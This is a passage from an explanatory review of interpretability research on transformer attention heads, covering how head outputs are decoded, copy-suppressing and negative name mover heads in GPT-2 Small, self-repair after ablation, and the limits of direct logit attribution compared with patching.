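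Huang and colleagues applied the method to 25 heads in the upper half of the model, which they chose because these heads often contribute to factual answers. Six of them almost always carried only the relation, when they carried anything. The texts for L24H24, for example, might share only the phrase "developed by". Five heads almost always carried information about the subject. The rest varied from prompt to prompt, such as L35H19, which carried "related to the Philippines" on one prompt and the relation "performs on" on another.

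Different heads also moved different facts about the same subject. For Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian political economist, one head's output indicated that he was an economist, and another's indicated the language or nationality of the region around Austria. The heads tended to move the subject's best-known attribute whether or not it was relevant to the prompt. For example, on one prompt about a company's owner, a head's output indicated that the subject was related to audio.

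These results, from a different model and method, agree well with the additive account. Huang and colleagues add that DLA often shows the same information for these heads, which makes it less likely that the three types are an artefact of the unembedding. Their method is less informative about the query account because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. If the relation made a head write the same thing twice as strongly, the set of matching texts would stay the same. Huang and colleagues also warn that they studied only 25 heads and that querying may occur too.

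In one case, a head's output correctly predicted that GPT-2 XL would confuse two universities. The head's output for York University, which is in Toronto, matched its output for other subjects related to Canada. Its output for "U of York" also matched this group, but its output for "University of York", which is in England, did not. Given "U of York is located in", the model ranked "Toronto" second and did not have "England" in its top twelve. With the full name, "England" was in the top twelve.

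### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

The heads described so far mostly work together. Yu and colleagues used their false-capital prompts to make these heads compete. They paired each of 248 countries with every wrong capital, which gave 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4B answered with the true capital, learned in training, 43% of the time and with the false one from the prompt 26% of the time. It gave the true capital more often for countries that were common in its training data.

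They decoded the heads on 200 prompts and defined two kinds: memory heads, which consistently favour the true capital, and in-context heads, which favour the capital in the prompt. They then multiplied the value vectors of the strongest head of each kind, L15H7 and L19H14, by a constant while the model ran.

Scaling the memory head by a negative constant made the model give the false capital 86.2% of the time and the true one 4% of the time. Other interventions had much weaker effects. Amplifying the memory head raised the share of true capitals from 43% to 50%. Amplifying the in-context head raised the share of false capitals by 12 percentage points and lowered the share of true ones by about 20 points.

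The 86.2% figure overstates how much the model normally relies on L15H7. Multiplying by a negative constant reverses the head's contribution, so the head pushes "Warsaw" down, whereas multiplying by zero would only remove the contribution. The intervention also raised the number of answers beginning with "The capital of", the country's name and "is" from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of these gave the false capital. Nearly all the false answers were therefore near-copies of the prompt's first sentence. Yu and colleagues suspect that turning the head down makes the model copy more from the prompt, which is different from erasing a fact.

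The effect didn't carry over to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts. There, the same interventions lowered the shares of both memorised and in-context answers and raised the share of invalid ones. One would expect this if L15H7 is a geography head rather than a general switch between memory and prompt, and Yu and colleagues had already found mostly geographical words in its weights. Another head, L11H11, had a similar effect on the capitals, even though its weights did not decode to a recognisable topic.

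The memory heads may be the same heads that other researchers found while looking for something else. In Pythia-2.8B, Yu and colleagues chose L17H17, which has the same number as the subject head that gives "Italy" for the Colosseum. In GPT-2 XL they chose L35H19, which has the same number as the head that carried either the Philippines or "performs on". If all three papers number heads the same way, a memory head is probably an ordinary fact-extracting head whose output happens to oppose the prompt.

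### When the prompt doesn't name the subject

A subject head depends on the subject appearing in the prompt. Sakarvadia compared prompts that name their subject, such as "George Washington fought in the", with prompts that only describe it, such as "The first president of the United States fought in the". The second kind requires two steps of reasoning, or hops, because the model first has to work out who the prompt is about. On 106 handwritten pairs, GPT-2 Small gave the right answer an average probability of 15.7% when the prompt named the subject and 8.7% when it did not.

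Sakarvadia decoded the outputs of single heads on some of these pairs by applying the unembedding and a softmax, without the final normalisation. On "Russia is mostly located on the continent of", L9H8 promotes "Moscow", "Russian", "Kremlin" and "Putin". When the prompt begins with "The largest country in the world" instead, the head promotes only common tokens, such as a comma, a line break, "the" and "and".

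Other pairs show partial success. For "Barack Obama was a member of the", L9H8 ranks "Obama" first. For "The first black president of the United States was a member of the", "Obama" comes 28th, after words such as "NAACP" and "Baltimore". L10H0 ranks "Oswald" eighth for a prompt about who assassinated John F Kennedy. When "the 35th president of the United States" replaces Kennedy's name, "JFK" still comes 15th, but "Oswald" is not among the 30 tokens listed. These are selected examples, and Sakarvadia doesn't report how often the contrast appears.

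L9H8 behaves like a subject head even where it succeeds. Its top 30 tokens include "Moscow" and "Putin", which are associated with Russia, but neither of the continents, "Europe" and "Asia". The head seems to write tokens associated with the named subject, while other components handle the relation.

Sakarvadia then tried to supply the missing subject. For the prompt "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", Sakarvadia added together the unembedding vectors for the tokens of "The Great Barrier Reef", scaled the sum and inserted it into an attention layer's output. This reverses the decoding step by turning words into a vector that a head might have written. The injection raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%. The largest increase in the right answer's probability across the experiments was 424%.

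This is consistent with the model failing because no head writes the subject's name, but it could also have a simpler explanation. The unembedding vectors of related words tend to be similar, so a vector made from "Great Barrier Reef" may raise the logit of "Australia" directly, without any later component looking up where the reef is. Measuring the injected vector's own DLA on "Australia" would show how much of the increase comes from this similarity.

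## How are heads that suppress tokens recognised?

Yu and colleagues defined a memory head as one whose output favours the true capital over the false one in the prompt. If the prompt gives London as the capital of Poland, a head could do this by raising the score of "Warsaw" or by only lowering the score of "London". A list of the head's top tokens would show the increase but not the decrease. Some of the best-studied heads in GPT-2 Small mainly lower token scores, which puzzled researchers at first because the lowered token was often the right answer.

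### The bottom of the list

A head lowers a token's logit by writing against that token's unembedding vector. Suppose the head output is $a^h=-c\,u_w$ for some token $w$ and a positive number $c$. Leaving out the normalisation and centring, its score for any token $v$ is

$$a^h\cdot u_v=-c\,(u_w\cdot u_v)$$

The score of $w$ itself is $-c\,\|u_w\|^2$, which is the lowest in the vocabulary unless another token has a longer vector in a similar direction. The highest-scoring tokens are those whose vectors happen to point away from $u_w$. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens will always contain some, and they need not be related to $w$.

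In the toy model, negating the earlier head output gives (−1.0, −1.2). With the scale still at 2, the scores are 1.1 for "bread", 0.1 for "Spain", −0.1 for "Rome" and −1.1 for "Italy". Someone who read only the top token might call this a food head, but it could equally be a head that suppresses "Italy". The scores for "bread" and "Italy" are equal in magnitude only because their toy vectors are exact opposites. Real unembedding vectors rarely come in opposite pairs, so one would expect a suppressed token's score to be much larger in magnitude than any of the top scores.

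Suppression is even harder to see in probabilities. Normalising this head output by itself and applying a softmax gives "bread" a probability of 0.77 and "Italy" 0.01. In a real vocabulary, nearly every token has a probability close to zero, so a token that the head suppresses looks like the thousands it hardly affects.

A trained lens can get the sign of a head's effect wrong. If a head's output always points away from the word the model is about to produce, a lens fitted to the model's final prediction can reduce its loss by reversing the vector. The lens would then list the suppressed word first, as if the head promoted it.

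Logit differences have a milder version of the same problem, since raising the logit for "Warsaw" by one and lowering the logit for "London" by one change the difference equally. Checking each token's centred score separately shows which of them the head affects.

### Name movers and negative name movers

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found two suppressing heads while studying how GPT-2 Small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, which appears twice. Across 100,000 sentences built from templates, the logit of the right name was 3.56 higher than the subject's on average, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases.

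Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that affect the output directly. They replaced each head's output with its output on sentences containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits only along paths that avoid other attention heads. Those paths can still pass through later MLP layers, so this direct effect is a little broader than the one measured by a direct logit attribution (DLA) score.

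Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly reduced the model's preference for "Mary", the right answer. Wang and colleagues call these name mover heads because they attend to a name and copy it to the output. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 greatly increased the preference for "Mary", so these two heads, the negative name mover heads, reduce that preference in an ordinary run.

The name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, and the more one of them attends to a name, the more it writes in that name's direction (the correlation is above 0.81). The negative heads behave similarly, except that they write in the opposite direction of the names they attend to.

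Wang and colleagues also checked the weights by passing the stream vector of a name after the first MLP layer through a head's OV matrix, decoding the result and counting how often the name was in the top five tokens. This happened more than 95% of the time for each name mover and less than 20% for an average head. For the negative heads, they first reversed the sign of the OV matrix, so that the tokens the head suppresses most ranked highest. The name was then in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

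The negative heads have a substantial effect. In a reduced model that kept only the 26 heads Wang and colleagues consider responsible for the task, removing one of the two negative heads left a logit difference between "Mary" and "John" of 3.13 or 3.27, depending on which head was removed. Removing both gave 4.07, so removing the second head more than doubled the odds of "Mary" over "John".

A head can also suppress a name without directly lowering its logit. L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 attend mainly to the second "John" and change the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to the first "John". The four heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Wang and colleagues estimate that reversing the position information would lower the logit difference by about 4.6, and reversing the name information by about 2. There is no reason to expect "John"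 near the bottom of these heads' decoded lists, so checking there finds only the heads that act on the logits directly.

### Copy suppression

The negative heads lower the right answer on nearly every sentence in the task involving people's names. Wang and colleagues noticed that these heads also lower the correct next token when a sequence of random tokens repeats, so the behaviour isn't specific to names. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) then found a description of one of these heads, L10H7, that fits both cases and most ordinary text.

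In the example "All's fair in love and", the components before L10H7 predict "love" again. At the position of "and", L10H7 attends back to "love" and writes against its unembedding vector. This lowers the logit of "love", and the model continues with "war". An accompanying post, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, reports that the model produced "love and love" when L10H7 was ablated. L10H7 also suppresses "Adobe" after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess". Without the head, the model would give too much weight to "Adobe" and too little to "passwords".

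McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. On the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers have already predicted "Mary", and "Mary" occurs earlier in the text, so L10H7 lowers it. Copying happens to be right for every sentence in that dataset. The head reduces the model's confidence in "Mary", though not by enough to change the top prediction. (Copy suppression is also one cause of self-repair, since a head has nothing to suppress once the copying heads are gone.)

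To see how often this happens in ordinary text, they used OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where L10H7 helped the model most, which account for half of the head's benefit. An example counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- Just before L10H7, the logit lens showed a token from earlier in the text among the model's ten most likely predictions.
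- That token was one of the two that L10H7 attended to most.
- It was among the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

These conditions held in 80% of the sample. Checking the last condition means reading the bottom of the list directly, which is appropriate for this head because most of its effect on the model's loss goes straight to the logits. Some of the rest passes through L11H10.

### The evidence in the weights

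McDougall and colleagues next examined what L10H7 writes when it attends to a single token. They used the first MLP layer's output for each token instead of its raw embedding, because in GPT-2 Small this output largely takes over the embedding's role. (Removing the raw embeddings from the stream after that layer even lowered the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.) The head's OV table is then

$$\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)\;W_{OV}^{L10H7}\;W_U$$

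If a head performs copy suppression, the diagonal entries, which show how attending to a token changes that token's own logit, should be strongly negative. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. By chance, this would happen for about 0.02% of tokens. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of", "that", "their" and "the".

The weights also predict what the head does on real text. McDougall and colleagues decoded what L10H7 wrote from each OpenWebText token that received more than a tenth of its attention. The attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases. Quite often it was in the top ten but another token was suppressed more than any other, and in 90% of those cases that token was closely related to the attended one. After "private prisons", for example, the head can attend to "prisons" and suppress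 "prison" most. The similarity of the unembedding vectors explains only part of this.

To examine the head's attention, they calculated how strongly it would attend to each token if the residual stream contained only the unembedding vector of one predicted token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the strongest match was the predicted token itself. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head might have been matching similar vectors. To test this, they repeated the calculation with the first MLP layer's output on both sides. The match was much weaker, which suggests that the head responds to predictions rather than to repeated input tokens.

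### Stripping the head down

All this shows that L10H7 suppresses copies, but it might do many other things too. McDougall and colleagues tested whether it does by removing everything except copy suppression from the head's output and checking how much the model's predictions changed.

Take "All's fair in love and" again. L10H7's output at "and" splits into one vector $r_j$ per source token. The test keeps only the vectors from the 5% of source tokens that the model most strongly predicts at that point, according to the logit lens. It replaces the others with their averages. Here "love" survives. The test then discards every part of its vector except the part that lowers "love":

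$$\tilde r_j=\min\!\Big(0,\;\frac{r_j\cdot u_{t_j}}{\|u_{t_j}\|}\Big)\,\frac{u_{t_j}}{\|u_{t_j}\|}$$

where $t_j$ is the token at position $j$. If the head raised "love" instead, the minimum would be zero and nothing would be left.

They compared the resulting predictions with the model's normal ones using the KL divergence. As a baseline they replaced the head's whole direct contribution with its average. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

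$$1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{stripped}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{averaged}}}$$

and for L10H7 it comes to 76.9%. In the 1% of cases where averaging out the head did the most damage, the share was 88.1%.

Most of the missing 23% comes from restricting the head's output. The share was 95.2% with only the source tokens restricted and 81.1% with only the output restricted. One likely reason is that the head also suppresses closely related tokens. When it attends to "prisons", the test keeps only the "prisons" direction and loses part of the effect on "prison".

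L10H7's 76.9% was the highest score of any head in the last three layers, but McDougall and colleagues found that many of the others also kept more than 50% of their effect under the same restrictions. The test is therefore less demanding than its 0 to 100% scale makes it look. The result also depends on the measure. The stripped head preserves 82% of L10H7's average benefit to the model's loss, but only 45% when every change in loss, helpful or harmful, counts as a deviation. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that were already unlikely, so it misses cases where the head changes the logit of an improbable word that turns out to be correct.

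The explanation of how L10H7 attends to source tokens is weaker than its weights suggest. The test chooses source tokens by what the model predicts, but it doesn't show how the head detects the prediction. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the part of the residual stream that points along the source token's unembedding vector, they recovered 25% of the head's effect. Adding the directions of related tokens and a fitted correction for each token raised this to 61%. So L10H7 also relies on something else in the stream, which nobody has identified. *All's Fair in Love and Love* lists this as the project's main limitation and reports that the team long believed the unembedding direction was the main input, until a causal test showed otherwise.

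### Suppression that looks like recall

The same two heads also appear in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), which scored GPT-2's heads by how much they favour a false statement in the prompt over the fact the model learned. A typical prompt is "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The three name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, are among the heads that favour answers like "Indonesian", while L10H7 and L11H10 strongly favour the fact.

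L10H7 and L11H10 may favour "English" only by lowering "Indonesian", rather than by recalling a fact. They attend mainly to "Indonesian", the false answer. The paper calls this surprising, but it is less so if the heads are suppressing that token, because a copy-suppressing head has to attend to the token it lowers.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* tested whether such heads suppress only false statements or copying in general. Multiplying the heads' attention to a false answer by 5 or 10 made GPT-2 give the true answer more often, and a still larger factor made it produce other words. When the prompt stated the truth, strengthening the heads could make the model give the correct answer less often. The heads therefore seem to suppress whatever the model is about to copy, true or not.

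Yu and colleagues' definition of a memory head covers both heads that supply a fact and heads that suppress its competitor, so it is worth looking at the scores for "Warsaw" and "London" separately before calling a head a memory head.

### What is suppression for?

Wang and colleagues guessed that negative heads help the model "hedge" against confident mistakes. The training loss makes this plausible. Suppose a model gives a copied word a probability of 99% and a suppressing head reduces it to 90%. This raises the loss by about 0.1 when the copied word is right, and lowers it by 2.3 when the word is wrong, because every other word has become ten times as likely. The reduction therefore lowers the average loss if copying is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

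McDougall and colleagues found some support for this. L10H7 makes the model's predictions more spread out, while most other heads concentrate them, and by their measure it reduces overconfidence more than any other head. They also write that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident, which is hard to reconcile with this result, because removing a head that reduces confidence should make the model more confident. They warn that better calibration may be a side effect and not the reason the head exists. Calibration also doesn't explain why the model needs a separate head, since the copying heads could write less.

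Their second theory is that suppressing heads form to correct other heads that copy too much. Most words become more likely once they have occurred in a text, so some heads could learn early in training to copy them indiscriminately. The "love and love" example fits this theory. So does the weak suppression of function words, because an earlier "of" barely changes the chance that the next word is "of". But McDougall and colleagues point out that this weak suppression fits all of their theories.

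The third theory applies to models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In these models, a token's embedding predicts the same token again if it stays unchanged in the residual stream, and a suppressing head could cancel that prediction. This can't be the whole explanation, because suppressing heads also occur in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

McDougall and colleagues proposed checking the copying theory on models saved at different points in training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, have since done something close to this with the Mary and John task. Early in training, Pythia models temporarily prefer the wrong name. At its low point, after 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chooses the right name only 31.7% of the time, although its general language modelling keeps improving.

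At that stage a set of heads already copies the repeated name. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name improved the logit difference in all three model sizes, by 0.804, 0.285 and 0.381. When Dahiya and Blondin instead substituted a different name for the one the heads received from the first mention of the subject, the heads' contribution shifted to the substituted name.

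They then took the head that contributes most to the right preference in each fully trained model and looked at the same head at the low point:

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Attention to second "John", low point | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Attention to second "John", end of training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Output along "John", low point | −0.034 | −0.005 | −0.025 |
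| Output along "John", end of training | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| Fall in final logit difference without the head | 2.66 | 1.76 | 1.59 |

The copying appears before the suppression, and in the smallest model most of the head's attention to "John" appears within the next 1,000 steps. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the head's weights in the early model with the fully trained ones, the logit difference went from −0.753 to +0.849. In two separately trained GPT-2 models, the head that later suppresses tokens also had almost no effect early in training.

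The copying theory predicts this order, but the order doesn't prove it. Dahiya and Blondin note that the training data could produce the same order for other reasons, and that finding out would require changing how copying develops. Their heads, L8H9 and its counterparts, also lower "John", whereas L10H7 lowers "Mary", the right answer. They selected the head whose removal hurts performance most, which guarantees a helpful head and would have excluded L10H7, whose removal improves performance on this task. Dahiya and Blondin also didn't test whether their heads respond to a prediction of "John", as copy suppression requires, or just to "John" appearing twice.

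### How common are suppressing heads?

There is less evidence for models other than GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention-side calculation on every head in GPT-2 Medium, and two heads stood out. Both are among the model's three heads that most strongly oppose the right answer on the Mary and John task. This agreement between two independent measures is encouraging, but they didn't repeat the stripping test on GPT-2 Medium. They also found weaker cases in Pythia.

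Across the GPT-2 and Pythia models, heads that suppress the correct name also tend to suppress the next token in repeated random sequences. Olsson and colleagues had already described such anti-induction heads in larger models. After "Barack Obama … Barack", for example, these heads attend to "Obama" and make it less likely. L10H7 ranks first among GPT-2 Small's heads on both measures, so researchers may have found the same kind of head twice under different names.

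*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* extends its findings to three heads in Pythia-6.9B (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8). The effect of strengthening a head depends more on the kind of fact there than in GPT-2. A suppressing head in a larger model may therefore specialise in certain topics, and a test on a single kind of prompt could miss it.

In Llama models, McDougall and colleagues repeatedly found heads whose OV matrices have mostly negative eigenvalues. For some directions in the residual stream, such a head writes the opposite of what it reads. This is a sign of suppression, but it doesn't show that those directions correspond to tokens. They found no other head whose output aligns with the unembedding directions as closely as L10H7's, so reading the lowest-ranked tokens may work less well in larger models.

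There seems to be little published work on heads that suppress tokens in models released in 2025 or 2026. Even Dahiya and Blondin's October 2026 paper used model families from 2024 or earlier. Since *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* found that suppression was spread moderately over most heads, current models may well suppress copied tokens without any head as specialised as L10H7.

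## Does a head's decoded effect match its effect on the prediction?

L10H7 lowers the logit of "love" because earlier components have raised it. Ablating one of those components removes its contribution to "love" but also weakens L10H7's suppression, so the logit falls by less than the component's direct logit attribution (DLA) score. Decoding shows what a head adds to the final sum, but not how its output affects later heads and MLP layers.

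### Total, direct and indirect effects

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) separate a component's direct and indirect effects, which ordinary ablation measures together as the total effect. To measure the direct effect, they replace the component's output and keep every other component's output unchanged. To measure the indirect effect, they keep the component's original output but give later components the outputs they would have had after the replacement.

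With the normalisation scale fixed, a token's logit is a sum of DLA scores, so the total effect splits exactly:

$$\underbrace{\Delta\,\mathrm{logit}}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\Delta d_h}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\sum_{c\text{ after }h}\Delta d_c}_{\text{indirect}}$$

Here $d_c$ is the DLA score of component $c$, and $\Delta$ is the change in that score from replacing the output of head $h$. If the replacement is a zero vector, the direct effect is the negative of the head's DLA score.

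Suppose a head has a DLA score of +1 on "Italy", but ablating it costs only 0.3. Later components must have made up the other 0.7. This made-up example shows two ways it could happen:

| Contribution to "Italy" | Erasure, normal run | Erasure, head ablated | Backup, normal run | Backup, head ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier components | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| The head | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
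| A later component | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Final logit | 3.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

In both cases the direct effect is −1, the indirect effect is +0.7 and the total effect is −0.3, but the normal runs differ. With erasure, the later component cancels most of what the head wrote, so a score of +1 overstates the head's importance. With backup, the head supplies the full 1.0, so ablation understates its importance. Telling the two apart requires decoding the later component in both the normal and ablated runs.

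A head can also have a large total effect but almost no direct effect. This is true of the four heads in GPT-2 Small that steer the name movers' attention away from "John". It was also true of the early layers in the model that McGrath and colleagues studied.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the first known case of self-repair in GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about Mary and John. They ablated the name movers by replacing each head's output with its average output on sentences with three unrelated names. They found that other heads, which they called backup name movers, then began copying "Mary" to the output, which these heads don't normally do.

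McDougall and colleagues later measured how much each head contributes to this repair. They recorded how much every later head's contribution to the logit difference changed when they ablated the name movers, and divided each change by the sum of all the changes. The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, account for 39% of the repair. Their share requires no special backup mechanism, because the prediction of "Mary" that they suppress is weaker after the ablation.

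The backup heads respond differently. The name movers' output normally makes them attend less to the name, so when that output is removed, they attend more to the name and copy it. McDougall and colleagues also took the change reaching these heads' queries and removed its component along the unembedding vector of "Mary". Most backup heads responded about as strongly as before. They therefore depend mostly on a signal outside the direction that gives the name movers their DLA score for "Mary".

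"Backup" may be a misleading name for these heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that the heads sometimes move names in ordinary runs on more varied text. They also start moving names on the Mary and John task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally receive.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Using 1,209 CounterFact prompts, they ablated whole attention layers by replacing each layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They expected ablation to weaken the prediction at least as much as the decoded score implied, because it might also disrupt later components, but for most prompts and layers it weakened the prediction less.

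In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, also lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, the same share as in the made-up example.

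At layer 23 of 32, the compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes after ablation. This shows that the compensation was predictable, not that it restored 92% of the lost effect. By that depth, almost all of it came from MLP layers erasing less, so the idea of other attention heads taking over fits the earlier layers better.

Wang and colleagues suspected that networks learn to cope with missing components through dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout, and it still copes with missing components, so dropout can't be necessary.

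### Self-repair of single heads

Whole layers are a coarse unit, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text, mostly using 1 million tokens from the training data of the Pythia models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\,\mathrm{logit}-\Delta d_h$$

for the correct next token. In the example above, this is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7. It equals the indirect effect plus whatever the change in normalisation contributes.

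Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair when averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest, but the repair was usually incomplete. The results also varied a lot between tokens. In Pythia-410M, L20H14 has sizeable direct effects, but they show no clear correlation with how much ablating it lowers the correct token's logit. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head even raises that logit.

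Some of the self-repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from heads or MLP layers. Pythia models run the attention and MLP parts of a layer in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Heads there still showed self-repair, because the normalisation enlarges what remains after ablation, as in the earlier toy model. If the token's logit is 15, ablating a head with a DLA score of 1 leaves 14, and enlarging this by just 2% restores 0.28, so the logit falls by only 0.72.

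Replacing the output of L11H2 in Pythia-160M shrank the normalisation scale on 91% of the selected tokens when the replacement came from unrelated text, 99% when it was an average and 100% when it was zero. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, and treat the estimate as rough.

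Another part comes from a small number of neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the most important neuron made up for at least 10% of L30H8's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Rushing and Nanda looked at the signs of the neurons' effects in Pythia-160M. The top neuron there usually lowered the correct token's logit in the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation, which is the erasure pattern from the table. The important neurons vary with the prompt, and none was among the top ten for more than 16% of tokens.

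The two negative heads in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10, also compensate for each other. If L10H7 is ablated, the token it would have suppressed is still strongly predicted when L11H10 runs, so L11H10 suppresses it instead. McDougall and colleagues tested this by ablating L10H7's indirect paths but keeping its direct effect, so both heads suppressed the same token. The model's loss rose about twice as much as when they ablated every indirect path except the one to L11H10. Up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss therefore runs through L11H10. However, keeping this path made little difference to the KL divergence.

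Self-repair has the opposite sign for a suppressing head. Suppose L10H7 lowers the logit of "love" by 2 and L11H10 lowers it by 0.5. If ablating L10H7 makes L11H10 lower the logit by 1.5 instead of 0.5, the logit rises by only 1, which is half of L10H7's direct effect. The self-repair is 1 − 2 = −1.

### Do components react to damage?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating connection is already active in the normal run, and that ablation only makes it visible. The terms "backup" and "self-repair" suggest instead that components switch on when something breaks.

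Ahmad and colleagues had four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. They changed these neurons' values in steps, from those on the given statement ($\lambda=1$) to those on a version with the opposite truth value ($\lambda=-1$). At each step they measured how much 81 later units, such as neurons and parts of head outputs, contributed to the verdict.

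A unit that switched on in an emergency would stay flat and then jump. Most of the contributions instead followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. It was negative for 52 of these, so they worked against the main neurons. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between reasonably well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads the method could reach also followed a line, all with negative slopes.

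This account can apply to heads that look dormant. A unit with an own value of 0.7 and a slope of −0.7 contributes nothing in the normal run and 0.7 at $\lambda=0$, like the later component in the backup columns of the table. The unit is connected to the ablated head in both runs, but decoding its output in the normal run would show nothing.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure of roughly 30%. The two figures have different denominators and come from different interventions. Moving a neuron between its values on two nearly identical statements probably changes the size of the residual stream less than replacing a head's output with one from unrelated text. Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task with a one-word answer, and chose units whose weights decode to words about truth or falsity. It remains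 open whether most self-repair on ordinary text works the same way.

### When later heads erase an earlier one

Erasure can make decoding misleading even if nobody ablates anything. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied GELU-4L, a small model whose four layers they number from 0 to 3. They tracked how much of a head's output $b$ was still present in a later stream vector $a$, using the projection ratio

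$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the output is fully present, and 0 means that nothing is left in its direction.

For L0H2, the ratio stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output, together removing a median of 90.7% of it. Janiak and colleagues then subtracted L0H2's output from the input to these heads' value matrices. With that change, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on these heads reading L0H2's output.

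L0H2 may still matter, because components in between can use its output before other heads erase it. But its DLA score includes a contribution that those heads mostly cancel. On the model's top two tokens, L0H2's scores had a correlation of −0.702 with those of the erasing heads. The fitted line implies that these heads cancel about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. Someone who scored the heads one at a time might report that one head promotes a token and six suppress it, when the six are mostly erasing L0H2's output.

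Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts to exploit this. On "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and L0H2 has a substantial DLA score for "bottom" over "top". The score hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, so L0H2 favours "bottom" even when the text doesn't mention a cupboard. The same replacement greatly changed the scores of four other high-scoring heads. They built the prompts around tokens that L0H2 happens to favour, so the results show that DLA scores can mislead in this way but don't show that this is common.

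Erasure may be more widespread in newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of adjacent layers on about 100,000 tokens. In the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, each layer's update tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two updates are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

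The cancellation is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. MLP layers seem to do most of it, including cancelling the attention update just before them. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's update in the input to the next layer, the next layer opposed it more strongly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer tends to completely reverse some of the strongest directions in an update and reinforce others.

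They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Phi. Much of the detailed work on decoding heads used GPT-2, so its results may overstate how well DLA works on middle-layer heads in the other families. However, the measurements are for whole layers, so they don't show which heads' outputs the next layer reverses.

### Comparisons of DLA with patching

Recent comparisons give little reason to use DLA in place of intervention. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) patched all 1,600 heads of a model on ten decisions about one document and found no correlation between the heads' DLA scores and their actual effects. A single document is weak evidence, and many early heads would lower the correlation in any case because they affect the prediction indirectly, which DLA does not measure.

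*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied transformers that find formulas to fit data. Sets of components chosen by DLA were consistently larger than those chosen by patching, and there was no obvious cutoff score for adding components.

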